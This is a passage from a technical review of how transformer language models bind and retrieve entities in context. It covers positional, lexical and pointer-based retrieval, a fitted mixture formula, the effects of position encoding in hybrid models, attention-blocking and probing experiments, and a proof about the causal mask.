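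In the lists of names and foods, a pointer to a place would behave like the group number and produce "Joe" in the example above. The similarity of the routes therefore does not imply that they carry similar information. Gandikota and colleagues could also follow their pointer from one set of heads to the next, whereas the knockouts in Gemma 2 2B blocked links between positions and did not show which heads were responsible.

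To find out what the reflexive pointer contains, researchers would need to isolate it inside the attention queries and keys. Lee and colleagues have come closest. They split the attention query at the last position into three parts, so that the score for position $j$ becomes

$$s_j = \frac{(q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{lexical}} + q_{\text{rest}}) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The first part matches group numbers, the second matches the query entity, and the third is whatever remains. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, the third part contributed to the scores. That contribution is not evidence of pointers, because in the texts the object came before its box and the question asked for the box. The object's position could not hold a pointer to a box that came later.

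Their method could be applied to a leftward question. It compares attention keys that match the attention query in one respect with keys that do not, and takes the difference between the average products:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_{+}^{\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_{-}^{\top}]$$

For "Who loves tea?", $k_{+}$ could be the key at "Tim", and $k_{-}$ the key at the same position in a copy of the text with "Max" instead of "Tim". The text before the name is identical in both copies, and the mask excludes everything after it, so the keys would differ only because of the name. Group numbers would largely cancel out. The main directions of $\Delta C$, averaged over many names, would show which features of a name the pointer has to match. If "Ann" and "Anne" had nearly the same label, the pointer would depend on something broader than the exact token.

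Oh and Demberg offer a way to check whether such a label controls where a head attends. Using texts about swapped boxes, they transplanted the attention weights of selected heads in Gemma 2 9B from one text to another, without replacing the vectors those heads read. When the other text required an object from a different place in the list, the transplant raised the score of the object at that place in the original text by 6.79. When the other text had a different object at the same place, the score of that new object rose by only 0.26. The transplant therefore transferred the place to attend to rather than the object found there. The questions asked for an object that came after its box, so the result concerns group labels. Repeating the experiment with the question reversed would show whether the same heads can also follow a pointer made from the target.

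## How models combine the three mechanisms

In ordinary text, the group number, the query entity and the pointer all lead to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made them lead to different items, models usually answered by group number at the start and end of the list. In the middle, models also relied on the pointer if the target came first in its group, on the query entity if it came last, and on both if it came in between.

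Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B followed this pattern on all ten tasks, which ranged from laboratory experiments to Python dictionaries. It also held when each clause used a phrasing picked at random from 12 options, such as "is stored in" or "ended up in".

Another test on Gemma 2 2B made the group number agree with the pointer when the target came first, and with the query entity when the target came last. The model then consistently returned the item that both signals led to. This helps explain why models answer ordinary questions correctly even though each signal alone is unreliable or sometimes unavailable.

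### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the mixture with a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$ is the group with the transplanted number, $i_L$ is the group that contains the transplanted query entity, and $i_R$ is the group that contains the item the pointer leads to. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. The positional term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which also raises the scores of neighbouring groups:

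$$\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-i_P)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

The width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ lies in the list of $n$ groups. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lexical and reflexive weights each have a separate value for every group, so for 20 groups the formula has 44 numbers to fit, which are these 40 weights plus $w_{\text{pos}}$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

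In the earlier list, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The transplanted vector contains the number "second", the query entity "pie" and a pointer to "Ann", so $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 3$ and $i_R = 1$. Suppose $w_{\text{pos}} = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and the pointer's weight is 3. The lexical weight is 0 because the target comes first in its group.

| Name | Positional term | Reflexive term | Score | Probability | Probability without the reflexive term |
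|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.21 | 3 | 4.21 | 85% | 22% |
| Joe | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 | 9% | 48% |
| Pete | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 | 4% | 22% |
| Tim | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 2% | 9% |

The pointer has more weight than the number here, so "Ann" is the most likely answer. If the pointer and the number both led to "Joe", with the pointer's weight unchanged, the probability of "Joe" would be 95 percent.

The formula also explains why the number outweighs the other mechanisms at the ends of a list. The bell curve's peak adds $w_{\text{pos}}/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ to the score, so a wider curve has a lower peak. With $w_{\text{pos}} = 5$, the peak is 4.0 for a width of 0.5 and only 0.7 for a width of 3. A pointer with a weight of 3 would outweigh the wide curve but not the narrow one. In the fit for targets in the middle of their group, the curve was narrow for the first groups, wider in the middle of the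 list and narrower again towards the end.

### Which terms the formula needs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions on Gemma 2 2B for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, using the task about musicians and their instruments. They averaged the model's probabilities for each combination, fitted the formula to 70 percent of the combinations, and kept 15 percent for testing.

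They compared the formula's probabilities $p$ with the model's probabilities $q$ by Jensen–Shannon similarity:

$$\mathrm{JSS}(p,q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}\right), \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. The two probability columns in the example above have a similarity of 0.69, although their most probable names differ. So the formula can get a score that looks fairly high and still often predict the wrong answer.

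| Formula | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without both of these | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All probability on the group with the transplanted number | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
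| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, and position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability. But this position-only version puts all the probability on one group, so near misses get no credit. A bell curve without the other two terms reaches 0.69 to 0.84. Much of the improvement over the older account therefore comes from allowing the group number to be imprecise.

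As expected from the mask, the lexical term is almost useless when the target comes first (removing it worsens the result by only 0.01), and the reflexive term is almost useless when the target comes last (removing it worsens the result by only 0.02).

Gemma 2 2B uses whichever mechanism the mask leaves available, although the mask does not require it to. Removing the reflexive term worsens the result by 0.26 when the target comes first, and removing the lexical term worsens it by 0.19 when the target comes last. The direction of retrieval, which matters because of the mask, explains this reversal better than one mechanism being stronger than the other.

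Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal on this task but relies more on the number. Removing the reflexive term lowers the score by only 0.08 when the target comes first.

All these scores are for averaged probabilities in texts where the signals conflict, so 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers.

### How the signals boost and suppress one another

The three signals also affect each other's strength, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "competitive synergy". They kept the transplanted number at group 6 and the pointer at group 14, and moved the group containing the query entity along the list. When that group was near group 6, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional signal weaker. When it was near group 14, the pointer suppressed the lexical signal. When the lexical and positional signals were far apart, neither affected the other.

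Addition accounts for one of these effects. If the query entity is in group 7, the bell curve around group 6 also raises the score of group 7, making the lexical peak higher. But the formula has no term that would lower the positional peak, or the lexical peak near the pointer. It still fits well, so the effects it leaves out probably matter little on average.

Signals can also add up inside a single attention head. Lee and colleagues split a head's scores into parts. In one example, the order part gave some score to one wrong box, and the identity part gave some to another. Such errors need not change the answer, because they fall on different boxes while both parts support the right one.

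### Longer lists and longer texts

Adding groups to a list also makes the text longer. To separate the two effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with neutral sentences until they were as long as a list of 20. Padding changed the mixture only slightly, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

Adding neutral phrases, such as "this logic is easy to follow", between the groups of a list about boxes had little effect on Gemma 2 2B's mixture of mechanisms until the text was about ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on the group number, even though the number was becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the number carried almost no information in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

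The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts. They describe the weakening only for the lexical mechanism, so it is unclear whether pointers also weaken in the same way.

Filler between the list and the question may remove the advantage of the last pairs. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of names with assigned tasks, followed by 256 unrelated tokens and a question about one person's task. Recall was best for the start of the list and did not improve again at the end. Wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than chance. The comparison with Gur-Arieh and colleagues does not isolate the filler's effect, and the two studies also examined different kinds of error. Ravulapalli and Chadha studied mistakes on ordinary questions,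 while Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the signals conflict, which forces an imprecise number to compete with the other signals.

The mixture of mechanisms measured with one kind of prompt may not apply to another. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when an object was removed from one box, Gemma models also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, in a pattern that suggests an imprecise position label. The pattern nearly disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

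### Position encoding and the mixture in 22 models

The nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied all use rotary position encoding in every layer, which rotates each attention query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between them. Many newer models are hybrids, which vary the encoding from layer to layer. Some hybrids use different rotation speeds in different layers, and others have layers with no position encoding. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra compared nine hybrids with 13 models that apply rotary encoding the same way in every layer.

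They ran the same kind of intervention on lists of 20 groups, with 1,000 samples for each of 29 combinations of task and target. They then divided the number of answers that followed the group number by the number that followed the query entity or the pointer. The table shows six of the 22 models:

| Model | Encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | No match | No effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
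| Qwen2.5 72B | uniform | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | uniform | 33.0% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 25.1% | 8.2% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | uniform | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 8.0% | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | hybrid | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 30.8% | 6.1% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | hybrid | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 2.4% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 2B | hybrid | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 0.28 |

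Every uniform model has a ratio of at least 0.59, and every hybrid has a ratio of at most 0.53. However, the models on either side of the boundary, Llama 3.1 8B and Command R7B, have similar ratios, and the two groups overlap on some individual tasks.

The ratio leaves out answers that match none of the mechanisms. In the earlier experiments, many such answers came from groups near the one with the transplanted number, so some of them probably reflect an imprecise number. If we counted all of them as positional, the hybrid SmolLM3 would have a higher ratio than Llama 3.1 8B and the two smaller Gemma 2 models, but most hybrids would still rank low. The general tendency for hybrids to rank low is therefore more reliable than the clean separation.

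Models that replace some attention layers with recurrent ones do not fit either group well. Enouen and Galhotra tested three such models, with ratios from 0.59 to 0.72. In RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite 4.0-H 1B, nearly half of the answers matched none of the three mechanisms. These models may use another method of retrieval, or their small size may explain the mismatch.

### The same training with different encodings

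The 22 models also differ in their size and training data. For a controlled comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had trained for *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. The three designs have 665 million parameters each and share the same training settings:

- The uniform model has full attention and rotary encoding in every layer.
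- The window model alternates full attention with sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. It has rotary encoding in every layer.
- The hybrid alternates in the same way but has rotary encoding only in the window layers.

After training on 100 billion tokens, in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the designs gave these results on the box task:

| Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | No match | Ratio |
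|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 24.1% | 0.30 |
| Window | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 31.9% | 0.40 |
| Hybrid | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 20.0% | 0.14 |

Adding windows did not reduce the use of group numbers, but adding windows and removing the position encoding from the full-attention layers did. After further training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the ratio was 0.26 with neither change, 0.27 with windows alone and 0.13 with both. This is much better evidence than the comparison of 22 models that position encoding affects the mixture.

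The reflexive shares are tiny because of how the task is worded, so they are not evidence that these models rarely use pointers in general. The text has the form "the pen is in Box A", and the model has to complete a sentence such as "The pen is in Box". The target, the box letter, comes last in its group, so the object can form part of the letter's address but cannot hold a pointer to it. The experiment therefore shows a shift from group numbers to lexical retrieval, but it does not test whether hybrids also use pointers more when the target comes first. The 22-model comparison did include such questions, and there Gemma 3 27B followed the pointer in 42.5 percent of all samples.

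Enouen and Galhotra suspect that group numbers are harder to form in hybrids. The window layers encode position but cover only a short stretch of text, while the full-attention layers cover all of it but must infer position. A linear classifier could identify a box's place in the list from the model's vectors with 94.8 percent accuracy for the uniform model, 91.6 percent for the window model and 82.7 percent for the hybrid. It could identify the object in the box about 99 percent of the time in all three. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that the loss of position information caused the shift, because a classifier only tests whether information is present. They propose varying the window's size as a further test, since a smaller window should make group numbers less precise.

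Qiao and colleagues limited different layers of their alternating models to about 2,000 tokens. Predictions on long documents became much worse when they limited the full-attention layers, but hardly changed when they limited the others.

### Effects on long-context tasks

Enouen and Galhotra also tested the three designs on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks that require finding and using information in long texts. They added a task with four keys and their values, in which the model had to return the value of one key. Each key consisted of four words joined by hyphens, and the researchers varied how many words the keys had in common. These are the percentage scores at 16,000 tokens:

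| Task | Uniform | Window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, all 13 tasks | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Return all the values of one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values of several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Answer questions about documents | 38.7 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| Four keys with no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Four keys with two words in common | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Four keys with three words in common | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

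The hybrid was far better at collecting several values but worse at choosing one key over similar ones. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to the hybrid's greater reliance on lexical retrieval. At 32,000 tokens, 82 to 94 percent of its errors on the four-key task were values belonging to another key.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model that uses group numbers still has to match the key in the question to the right key in the text before it has a number to look for, and similar keys should make that step harder too. The window model also did worse than the uniform model with similar keys, although it did not rely less on group numbers. At 32,000 tokens, about half of its wrong answers contained none of the four values, so confusion between keys was not the only problem.

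Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, offer another explanation of why mixing encodings helps. They trained models in which some heads in each layer had rotary encoding and others had none. The heads without encoding were more likely to attend to the needed information, but they also spread their attention more widely. Adding random noise to the rotary heads hurt performance on long-context tasks more than adding the same noise to the heads without encoding. They conclude that the heads without encoding find the approximate location and the rotary heads filter out irrelevant material. A model that locates information only approximately could gather many values well and still confuse similar keys, whatever its mixture of the three mechanisms.

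## What the tokens in between hold

In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", six tokens stand between "Ann" and the final question mark. Each of them can attend to "Ann" and store something from that position. It may store content, which is the name itself in a form the model can output without going back to "Ann". Or it may store directions, such as a group number or a pointer, which help the last position find "Ann" but don't supply the name. An anti-induction head needs content, while the reflexive mechanism needs only directions, which the question's "pie" relays to the last position.

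Blocking attention in two places helps to tell these cases apart. If a model relies on only one route, it should answer as follows:

| Blocked link | Later tokens hold the name | Later tokens hold directions | Last position needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position to the name | right | wrong | wrong |
| Later tokens to the name | wrong | wrong | right |

### Copying a name in Qwen3-8B

He and colleagues blocked both links in Qwen3-8B-Base, using 100 well-known names such as "Einstein" and "Emily Dickinson" in five kinds of short prompt. One prompt said that Einstein is my friend and asked for my friend's name. Another listed an apple, a mouse, a person and a flute, and asked for the person's name. They counted an answer as exact if it contained the name as written in the prompt, and inexact if it identified the same person in another way.

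Their blocking method, which they call attention lobotomy, differs slightly from attention knockout. A knockout removes a token before the softmax, so the remaining tokens get more weight. He and colleagues removed the token $e$ after the softmax and left the other weights as they were:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \ne e} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The model therefore loses what it would have read from $e$, but doesn't read more from other tokens in the same step.

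When the last position could not attend to the name, almost every answer was a wrong name or no name at all. The other tokens, which He and colleagues call context tokens, could still attend to the name, but they evidently did not hold it in a form the model could output.

The opposite block also did damage. When the last position could attend to the name but the context tokens could not, almost half of the answers were inexact. The model answered "George" for "Orwell" and "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien", so it had identified the person but did not reproduce the exact wording. In the friend and list prompts, many answers were wrong. For example, when the person in the list was "Nobel", the model answered "Mouse".

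In these two prompts, the context tokens had been directing the last position's attention to the name. Once the context tokens could no longer attend to the name, the last position also attended to it much less in the late layers. When the researchers restored the last position's attention to the name to its original strength, almost all answers identified the right person again. In the other three prompts, this attention hardly changed, so the loss of exact wording there needs another explanation.

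The context tokens don't need much access to the name. In the friend and list prompts, the researchers let them attend to it in only two of the model's 36 layers at a time. Access in layers 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20 restored much of the exact copying, and layers 5–6 worked well for both prompts.

He and colleagues conclude that context tokens guide attention without storing information about the entity. But the context tokens must store some information about it, because their attention to the name can affect later positions only by changing their vectors. That information may be very limited. In the list prompt, they would only need to store that the third item is a person, not which person.

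### An exception for close descriptions

Some context tokens may hold more. The researchers added a short description after each name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", and again blocked the last position from attending to the name. Most answers were still wrong, but the number of correct ones rose substantially. Descriptions of somebody else did not help, and neither did "a human", which was accurate but applied to everyone.

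He and colleagues infer that a description can store the name if it is accurate and closely associated with the person. They chose descriptions that fit several people, such as "a physicist", which could mean Newton or Einstein. However, a model that has to name a physicist may well guess Einstein. Guessing would also explain why the wrong descriptions and "a human" didn't help. Blocking the description from attending to the name would distinguish the two explanations, because the description would then help only if the model were guessing.

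### The layers that copy the name

To find out where the copying happens, He and colleagues gave the last position access to the name in only a limited window of layers. They call this method genie-in-a-bottle, and it takes three runs:

1. They run the prompt with the name up to the start of the window and save the vector at the name's position.
2. They put this vector into a run that has an unrelated token in place of the name, continue to the end of the window, and save the vector at the last position.
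3. They put that vector into the last position of a fresh run with the unrelated token, and let the model finish its answer.

The researchers blocked context tokens from attending to the name's position in every run. They excluded prompts for which this restriction alone led to a wrong name or garbled text, and they counted exact and inexact answers together. The results therefore show where the model retrieves the person's identity, but not necessarily the exact wording.

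Windows in the first half of the model never produced a correct answer. With windows of eight layers, success peaked around layer 20, collapsed around layer 24 and partly recovered towards the end. The best windows of 12 layers came close to full success. Blocking the name in eight layers at a time gave matching results, with the most damage just past the middle of the model and at the end, and little near layer 24 in four of the five prompts. Two groups of late layers therefore do most of the copying.

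The early layers still contribute. In another version, layers outside the window could attend to the unrelated token in the name's place. Success generally rose, especially for late windows, even though the wrong token now competed with the right one. Attending to a position early on seems to help later layers read from it, whichever token was there at first.

### Two characters on one token

Bogdan and Lindsey used 10,000 texts, each about eight characters, to find that a model stores a character's trait in two forms. Four sentences described each character and implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or curiosity. The researchers took Qwen3-32B's vector from layer 45 of 64 at every full stop and trained a probe, a classifier that reads information from vectors, to identify the traits of all the characters described so far.

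An ordinary probe has one set of weights for each trait. This one had several complete sets, called slots, and learned which to use for each character at each position:

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $W_k$ turns it into trait scores using slot $k$, and $R_e$ decides how much each slot counts for character $e$. If the model stored a trait in the same form everywhere, extra slots would add little. In fact the second slot added a lot:

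| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The texts give 36 pairs of a description and a character introduced by that point. In eight pairs, the correct answer is the trait of the character being described, and in seven it is the trait of the character just before. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the rest would score 27 percent. One that also always got the previous character right would score 46 percent. The results for one and two slots are close to these scores.

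The learned weights fit this interpretation. One slot specialised in the current character and another, the prior-entity slot, in the previous one. The traits of characters further back were harder to read, except for that of the first character in the list, which stayed readable deep into the text.

### What the model does with the previous character

The prior-entity slot helps the model answer questions about order. Bogdan and Lindsey gave the model lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked who came after Alice. Bob's tokens come after Alice's, so they can store that she was the previous character, and an attention head can search for tokens that store this. This is induction over whole characters instead of single tokens.

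To test this, they made a second list in which David, not Bob, came right after Alice. They transplanted the vectors at Bob's and David's sentences from that list into the original, leaving Alice's sentence unchanged. This shifted the model's preference from "Bob" towards "David". Transplanting only the attention keys had a larger effect than transplanting only the values. So at Bob's position, the information about Alice serves as an address, and Bob's name is the payload.

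The model also uses the previous character's trait to detect conflicts. In another experiment, it had to say whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. At the word for one character's trait, the researchers added a direction representing the previous character having the opposite trait. The model became more likely to answer "yes" when they added it to the input of the feed-forward parts, but not when they added it to the attention keys and values. The feed-forward parts therefore seem to compare the two traits at that position, so the model uses the stored trait for a comparison and not to report it.

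Similar transplants indicate that the model does not use this slot to name the tall character. Changing the previous-character information in Bob's sentence had almost no effect on which character it named, or on whether it reported that anyone in the list was tall. Changing the vectors in Alice's sentence affected both.

These transplants covered all the tokens of "Alice is tall." together, so they do not show whether the model takes the name from "Alice" itself or from a copy at "tall" or the full stop. A copy later in the same sentence may therefore be useful, even if the copy in the next sentence is not.

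### Readable information without a use

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simpler example of unused information, in models that process nested brackets. Probes could read from the vectors how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the nesting structure, and which was the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse.

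A model can encode the right answer and still not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model chose the wrong candidate from a text. In one test, a probe on the final layer still identified the correct candidate in 73.9 percent of them, about 37 times the chance rate.

A probe's failure to find information is also evidence, although the model may store that information in a form the probe cannot read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* used texts that listed the contents of seven boxes, gave instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then asked about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give about 50. Accuracy stayed below 30 percent when the probes had to predict which of the boxes held an object,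 compared with about 12 for guessing. Probes at the instructions also failed to find updated contents. The model seems to gather the relevant objects only after it reads which box the question is about, rather than keep a running record of every box.

The same study found that heads in the middle layers pass on an object's place in the text, which later heads use to fetch the object. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues described work similarly.

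### Two facts on one word

Bogdan and Lindsey also looked for texts in which a single token has to hold two separate facts. One example was "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares".

Because "food" comes after both names and both verbs, its position, or that of the full stop after it, has to record that Alice prepares it and Bob consumes it. The stored address has to pair each name with its verb, because the same names and verbs also come before "drinks" and a list of the preceding words would not tell the two apart.

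On 400 such prompts, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently. A model could reach 75 percent accuracy by storing only one fact per object, answering half of the questions from those facts, and guessing the other half.

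Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after "food", so the model can store the two facts at different positions. These controls suggest that the difficulty is storing both facts on one token, not the vocabulary or the question.

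The newer models might succeed by combining each name and verb into a single label, keeping the pairs in separate slots, or putting one pair on "food" and the other on the full stop. The test measured only answers, so it can't show which method they use. It also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing can first restate the text as separate sentences, which gives each fact its own position.

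### When later tokens do supply content

Some models store the content of a sentence at its full stop. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to judge whether statements followed from a short text. They then replaced the vector at one sentence's full stop with the vector from another's. For example, they replaced the one after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In a 24-layer DeepSeek model, replacing the vector at layer 4 made the answer fit the substituted sentence about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent at other layers. The effect was also strongest at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was almost none in Gemma. The fine-tuning may have encouraged this storage, so ordinary models might do it less.

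Deleting a passage's vectors from the KV cache tests whether later tokens hold its content or only pointers to it. The information should survive only if they hold content. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tried this with AI agents on three sets of 30 episodes. When only the passage's own vectors were deleted, its information still leaked in 13, 63 and 93 percent of episodes in the three sets. Also deleting everything computed from the passage stopped the leaks. This is evidence that later tokens store content, unless the agents' later text had also repeated the information in words.

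*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same two routes. A new token can attend to the unwanted passage itself or to later tokens, whose vectors the model computed after reading the passage. The method replaces the passage's vectors with learned ones and leaves the later vectors unchanged. On the kinds of task used in training, it nearly matched full recomputation for texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The later vectors still carry the passage's influence, but the learned vectors can counteract it.

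The opposite experiment is to compute later tokens without letting them attend to the earlier text. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, stored vectors for separate documents and then combined them in GPT-OSS-120B. The question could attend to every document, but the documents had not attended to one another. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one:

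| Question set | Documents | Full recomputation | Separately stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | one | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HotpotQA | several | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | several | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| MuSiQue | several | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Later documents evidently gain something useful from attending to earlier ones, but we can't tell from these scores whether they gain content or directions. As in the Qwen3-8B experiments, the final tokens could still attend to the original source but often did not use it fully.

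### Random letters and ordinary names

In anti-induction on random letters, the later token appears to supply the answer, which seems to conflict with the results for names. Veitsman and colleagues showed that the route through the later letter matters by disabling the anti-induction circuit. But this does not by itself show that the earlier letter's identity travels along that route, because a pointer would also have to pass through the attention values they replaced.

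Their small models trained from scratch give a stronger reason to think it does. The model they selected for finding a letter's left neighbour had only two layers, which is enough for the two attention steps needed to carry the neighbour itself. A pointer made from the neighbour's identity would need three steps: one to store it at the matching letter, one to bring it to the last position, and one to fetch the neighbour.

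A two-layer model could also use a position number as a pointer. The last position could copy the matching letter's position number and then attend to the position before that letter. But C-RASP[pos], the language that correctly predicted on which tasks these models would generalise to longer strings, has no operation for jumping to a position this way. Since the models did generalise on this task, they more likely carried the letter itself.

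The two kinds of task also make different demands. In a random string, the answer is a single token directly before the match, and a previous-token head can copy it without information about its meaning. The names in the Qwen3-8B prompts could be two tokens long, and the words around them didn't have to hold the answers to many possible questions. The last position could attend to the name itself, so a copy elsewhere would have helped little.

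Longer names are also harder to store in a single vector. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tried to reconstruct whole names from the vector at their last token. With Phi-2, they recovered 64 percent exactly when the model had only that vector, and 93 percent when it also had the surrounding text. The vector often lacks the name's full wording, so a later token that copies it may still need the original text to spell the name out.

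A model can also use a pointer and content together. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' "cod" test, the last position first held a pointer and, one layer later, the word itself. A probe that detected the word in the later layer would be accurate, but it wouldn't show how the word got there.

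## What has been proved about the mask, and what changing it achieves

Because the vector at a position ignores everything after it, a left-to-right transformer can't put a shuffled list back in order in the place where the list stands. Alur and colleagues prove this for any number of layers. Suppose that a list read A, B, C before somebody shuffled it into B, C, A. The model receives three numbers that describe the shuffle, followed by the three items:

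| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 3 | 1 | B | C | A |

The numbers give each item's original place, so A was first, B second and C third. The model succeeds if, after some layer, three neighbouring positions hold A, B and C in that order. There are only six positions, and B and C must follow A, so A must end up at position 4 or earlier. But A first appears at position 6. If X replaced A, the vectors at positions 1 to 5 would be identical, so the model would be wrong for at least one of the two lists.

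For the general case, let $Y$ be a list of $d$ items, one per row, and let the matrix $P$ describe the shuffle. The model receives $P$ and the shuffled list $PY$, and must output $Y$. If the shuffle changes anything, let $i$ be the place of the last item in $PY$ that is out of place. Every item after it is already where it belongs, so this item must belong at an earlier place $j$. In the input it is at position $d+i$. In the output, $d-j$ items must follow it, so it can be no later than position $d+j$. Since $j < i$, the item would have to move to an earlier position, which the mask prevents at every layer.

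Alur and colleagues add that a weaker version of the result holds when the items come before the description. Positions 4 to 6 would then come after all the items, so weights built for one shuffle could restore the list there, but no single set of weights could do so for every shuffle of three or more items. At position 4, the input so far would show only that the first item was originally second, so A could now be in either second or third place.

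### Removing the mask or adding blank tokens

Without the mask, two attention layers are enough. In the first, each item copies its number from the description, so B gets "2", C gets "3" and A gets "1". Only the second layer copies anything backwards. There, position 1 attends to the item numbered 1 and copies A from position 6, and positions 2 and 3 copy B and C in the same way.

The other solution keeps the mask and appends three blank tokens. The first layer works as before, and the second does its searching from the blank positions, which come after all the items:

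| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 3 | 1 | B | C | A | blank | blank | blank |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | B, 2 | C, 3 | A, 1 | blank | blank | blank |
| After layer 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | B, 2 | C, 3 | A, 1 | A | B | C |

The blank tokens give the model more positions to compute in but add no information. Alur and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the tokens a model writes while reasoning might help partly for the same reason, regardless of their content.

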